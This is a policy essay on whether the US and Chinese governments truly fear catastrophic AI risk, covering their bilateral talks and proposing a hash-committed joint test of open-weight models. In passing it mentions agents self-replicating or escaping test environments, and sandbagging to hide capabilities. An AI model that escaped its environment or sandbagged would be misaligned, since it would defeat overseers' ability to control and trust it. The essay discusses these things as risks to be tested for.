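| Prestige abroad | Efforts to dominate international standards | CnAISDA's launch in Paris |
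| Secrecy | The NSA's classified benchmark | Possible tests by the security services |
| Bureaucratic habit | A measurement agency measures AI | Several institutions share the work, as in semiconductors |

The first four can make a government look more worried about catastrophe than it is, and secrecy can make it look less worried. Rivalry is especially important in Washington. In June 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said America's "biggest risk" on AI was China getting ahead (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). An official who believes that could still want a large testing budget to measure how close China has come.

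Tests are the best evidence of a government's worry when it would have little other reason to run them. Testing whether a chatbot insults the Party is no evidence of fear of catastrophe, because censorship explains it. Marketing and censorship are weaker explanations for testing whether an agent can copy itself to new machines.

### Is China's concern real?

The best recent evidence that the Chinese government is worried comes from *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal. In mid-November 2026 it warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. A wish for prestige abroad is a poor explanation for the article, because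 *Qiushi* is written mainly for Party officials.

Other evidence supports this. Shanghai AI Laboratory tested models for self-replication and knowledge of chemical weapons, which the filing rules did not require. AI Frontiers reported that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, saw the lab's results as converging with American and British work in both the risks studied and the methods. The Commerce Ministry has proposed banning exports of technology for generating malicious code, which would restrict China's own companies. After President Xi's speech at the Shanghai conference in July, a leading safety researcher joked to Paul Triolo that Xi's comments on safety "could have been written by me".

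A sceptic could reply that nearly all of this evidence consists of statements, research or drafts. The CAC could add a serious biological weapons test to its filing process but hasn't. AI Frontiers found in 2025 that none of the Chinese companies that signed the international safety commitments in Seoul had fulfilled them, although compliance elsewhere was patchy too. The *Qiushi* article did not call for slowing down, and some readers took it as the journal's view rather than a change of policy. Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and no regulator is known to have asked the company to test for the danger that *Qiushi* described.

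The claim that China's concern is all for show fits CnAISDA fairly well, since the association was built mainly to talk to foreigners. It doesn't fit the laboratory's experiments or a warning addressed to Chinese officials. The concern seems real among scientists and seems to be spreading among leaders, but regulators have not yet put it ahead of growth when deciding what companies must do.

### Is Washington's?

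The American government has made larger sacrifices than the Chinese government. In June 2026 an American export order led Anthropic to take its best models offline, and officials then asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6. Industrial policy can't explain either decision, because both companies are national champions in a race that the president says he wants to win. Publicity is also an unlikely motive for the government's tests of AI models for nuclear risks, which are classified and have continued under a new president.

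But the administration has also removed a director of its main civilian evaluator and stopped the center's reports on American models. On the morning of his September summit with Xi, Trump posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and added, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" (the Justice Department). Two days earlier, he had told the United Nations that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control the technology, according to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026).

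Rivalry could also explain why the order against Anthropic barred only foreigners, since an official who feared catastrophe from any source would worry about American criminals too. But the order's scope is weak evidence of motive, because export law applies only to foreigners and the department had no other quick way to act.

Neither government has a single level of concern. The scientists who test models for nuclear risks may be very worried while the president is not. Likewise, Andrew Yao may be very worried while the officials who run China's filing system are not. American concern has mostly appeared in sudden decisions about particular models, usually over hacking. Chinese concern has appeared in non-binding documents and research that cover a wider range of dangers.

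### The expertise-authority gap

Asia Society's analysts suggest that a government may be worried but still act weakly because it is badly organised. They list five things a state needs to govern frontier models: technical evaluation, national-security review, an understanding of the effects on industry, diplomacy, and access to the top leaders. No single agency in either country has all five.

In Washington, the Commerce center has the expertise to test a model but no power to stop one. Bessent leads the talks with China because the AI dialogue grew out of trade negotiations, but the Treasury has a small staff and no tradition of work on AI. In Beijing, the Foreign Ministry speaks for China on AI but lacks the rank to direct the CAC, the planning agency or the army, and it relies on think tanks such as Tsinghua's for expertise. The analysts accept that mistrust and rivalry are fundamental,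 but they argue that even when two leaders want to cooperate, the result is "a channel rather than a process", because nobody below the leaders can both judge a model and carry out a decision.

The argument fits the diplomacy better than it fits what each government does at home. The NSA is highly skilled in cyberattack and also decides which models count as covered frontier models, so in that field one agency has both expertise and some authority, though it lacks breadth. The action against Fable doesn't fit the argument well either, because the evaluators and the export-control office belonged to the same department, yet the decision still depended on who had influence with the president.

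The argument is harder to make for China, where CAICT has testers and belongs to a ministry, the CAC has the power to refuse a chatbot, and the Party can tell both to work together. If the Party hasn't done so, the gap between testers and authority may be a symptom of low priority rather than the cause of inaction. The same is true to a lesser degree in the United States, where Trump announced a new AI task force within days of renaming the technology but has left the Commerce center without authority. Leaders who are frightened enough can usually reorganise a few offices, so the gap explains slow or clumsy action better than it explains years of inaction.

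### From Geneva to Shenzhen

The two governments first held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. A White House technology official and the State Department's acting envoy for emerging technology led the American side, while China sent officials from the Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania. That November in Lima, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. As of summer 2026, Asia Society counted that affirmation as the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries.

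The Geneva channel did not continue after the change of US president. Asia Society blames this on staffing the channel with generalists rather than involving institutions with technical skill and authority over frontier models. That may have contributed, but a simpler explanation is that the new administration set out to undo Biden's AI policy, which could have ended the channel even if engineers had staffed it.

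Beijing announced a new dialogue after Trump's visit in May 2026, but Washington did not at first issue a matching statement. In September, Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents that affect national security. China's commerce ministry then said the countries had held their first dialogue on AI, apparently not counting the earlier talks in Geneva.

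At the Washington summit later that week, Xi told Trump that the two sides could jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI, according to the Chinese account relayed in Stan's *‘Always under human control’* (2026). The governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with a meeting by November, and to set up a communication channel for incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs but said the two sides would also speed up work on military crisis communications. The White House said both countries would use the term "super intelligence", but *Urgent* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, announced a dialogue on "artificial intelligence".

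The channel's purpose is also unclear. Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody had explained which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other. An American agent that broke into a Chinese hospital would presumably qualify, but one that escaped from a test environment without doing damage might not, even though evaluators would learn more from the second incident.

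The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that on 10 November, nine days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, Bessent said he expected the two countries to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". This was the closest evaluators came to having a role in US-China cooperation.

In Shenzhen, Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, while Trump opposed global regulation, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The next day, Trump said they had agreed to do "some joint guardrails". Bessent said one was that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). China's short record of the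 meeting adds little. As of early December, neither government appears to have said whether the exchange on testing took place, or to have named an evaluator to take part. Trump and Xi may meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

Choosing the participants would be awkward for both sides. The Commerce center is the obvious American candidate, but its reports on Chinese models make it a politically difficult partner. Asia Society doubts the NSA, an intelligence agency, belongs in the early rounds. On the Chinese side, Yao and the Tsinghua scientist Zhang Yaqin have signed statements with Western colleagues on red lines for AI, and Concordia AI has done more than anyone to connect the two countries' safety communities unofficially. But none of them can negotiate for the state. Asia Society hopes the dialogue will push China to concentrate its frontier testing in a smaller, more powerful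 group of CnAISDA's members.

### The network without China

Government evaluators already have a forum, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The US Commerce and State Departments hosted its first meeting in 2024. Both the network and the Commerce center have since dropped the word "safety" from their names. The network's members compare methods and publish guidance, but it cannot inspect a company or approve a model.

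The obstacle to China's membership is more likely political than organisational. Joining would put Chinese state institutions in technical meetings with America's allies at a time when Washington accuses China of copying American models. CnAISDA's loose structure isn't enough to explain China's absence, since the Canadian and French institutes are also decentralised, as AI Frontiers pointed out. AI Frontiers also warned that the trade blacklisting of BAAI would discourage contact, even though the listing doesn't forbid non-commercial exchanges.

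China could follow the network's published guidance without joining, but it would have no say in its content, and its evaluators would miss the discussions in which members explain why their results differ. If WAICO, the Chinese-led organisation, writes its own evaluation standards, a developer might eventually have to pass two sets of tests that measure the same danger differently.

#### Recognising each other's tests

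Graylin and colleagues report that a number of people at the Shanghai conference, without prompting, supported an international standard for safety evaluation modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. Model weights are harder to track than uranium because a company can copy them without leaving a trace, so a common standard for tests is much more realistic than an inventory of dangerous models.

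A session on cooperation over advanced AI produced a more modest plan, which borrows from private international law. Courts in countries with different contract laws can handle a cross-border contract as long as they have rules for deciding whose law applies. Similarly, China and the United States could keep their own AI rules and agree on shared vocabulary, shared test suites and conditions for accepting each other's results. They could also agree on a common way to classify and report incidents, which the new channel needs.

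The model for this is the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972, in which the American and Soviet navies adopted rules to avoid dangerous encounters. Graylin notes that the two sides expected to remain adversaries. In his view, an arrangement is worth having if it improves on the status quo and gives each side something new to verify, even if Beijing gives up little. He also advises against starting with loss of control, which Chinese regulators find less persuasive than the danger of criminals or terrorists with cyber, biological or chemical weapons.

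Full mutual recognition, in which one government accepts the other's test in place of its own, is far off. Neither would let the other decide whether a model can attack its power grid. They could begin by checking whether their evaluators get the same score when they run the same test.

### A joint test that shares only scores

Suppose the Commerce center and Shanghai AI Laboratory agreed to test two open-weight models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and OpenAI's gpt-oss. Each institution can download both models, so neither has to give the other a model or ask a developer for permission.

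1. They check that they have identical copies by comparing hashes. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file.
2. They choose 100 public multiple-choice questions about repairing failed biology experiments, which a program can mark.
3. They fix the prompt, the token limit and the other settings, and agree to ask each question ten times.
4. Each side runs the test on its own computers. It writes its total scores and a long random number in a file, and sends the other side only the hash of that file.
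5. Once both hashes have arrived, they exchange the files. If a file matches its hash, its sender can't have changed the scores after seeing the other side's.

Asia Society thinks the two governments can discuss biological and nuclear risks more easily than cyberattacks, because neither wants third parties to acquire biological or nuclear weapons, while each suspects the other of hacking. Using public questions to compare the evaluators would hardly be a problem, because a leaked answer would raise both sides' scores equally. Public questions are normally a poor choice because models may have seen the answers in training.

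Repeating each question reduces the effect of chance on the gap between the two sides' scores. If a model has a 70 per cent chance of answering each question correctly and each side asks only once, the scores could differ by 13 percentage points through chance alone. With ten attempts per question, they would be within about 4 points of each other 95 per cent of the time.

A larger difference would mean that the two sides had run the test differently, perhaps because one had compressed the model or formatted the questions in another way. The Commerce center itself published two different ExploitBench scores for GLM-5.2 within a week in July. Matching American and Chinese totals would give each government some reason to take the other's published scores seriously, while a mismatch would give the engineers a specific technical problem to solve together.

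The exercise wouldn't show how dangerous the strongest closed models are or what either government tests in secret. It also wouldn't show that an evaluator is honest about models the other side can't run. But an evaluator that reports a false score for an open-weight model risks being caught, because anyone can repeat the test.

A first round would need only 2,000 short answers from each side, and a later one could use cyber tasks. The two sides could also exchange more than totals, though each additional detail would leak some information.

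| What the two sides exchange | What it would reveal | What it would leak |
|---|---|---|
| Total scores under fixed settings | Whether the evaluators agree | Almost nothing |
| A score for each question | Where they disagree | Some details of each side's setup |
| Best scores with free elicitation | How much each side can draw out of a model | The evaluators' skill |
| Full transcripts of cyber tasks | Why the results differ | Tools and working methods of attack |

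Free elicitation, in which each side uses its own methods, would be the most useful addition and the hardest to interpret. Suppose both sides score 30 per cent on a cyber test under fixed settings, and then the Americans reach 45 per cent and the Chinese 38 under free elicitation. The Americans may be better at elicitation, or the Chinese may have sandbagged to hide what they can do.

#### Why either side might refuse

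American officials would learn little about Chinese models from cooperating, since the Commerce Department's center already tests them on its own. They would also face criticism at home for working with a Chinese state laboratory. Using only public questions and software would ease legal concerns, because American export rules generally don't cover published information, but it wouldn't prevent that criticism.

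China has different reasons to hesitate. Its researchers want to examine closed American models, and this exercise would not give them access to any. The Chinese model would probably be the stronger of the two, so any alarming result would be about a Chinese product. Graylin found that Chinese laboratories earn a growing share of their revenue abroad, where a bad score from a joint test could hurt sales more than one from an American agency alone. Chinese participants in Shanghai also doubted that the United States would keep its agreements. New American restrictions on AI chips have since strained the truce further, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026).

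A third country could lower some of these barriers. Singapore belongs to the evaluators' network, and Singaporeans attended CnAISDA's meeting in July. Its evaluators could choose the questions, collect the hashes and run the same test themselves. The American and Chinese governments would then each accept an invitation from Singapore, which is easier to defend at home than an agreement with each other. If their scores differed, Singapore's score would help show whose setup was at fault.
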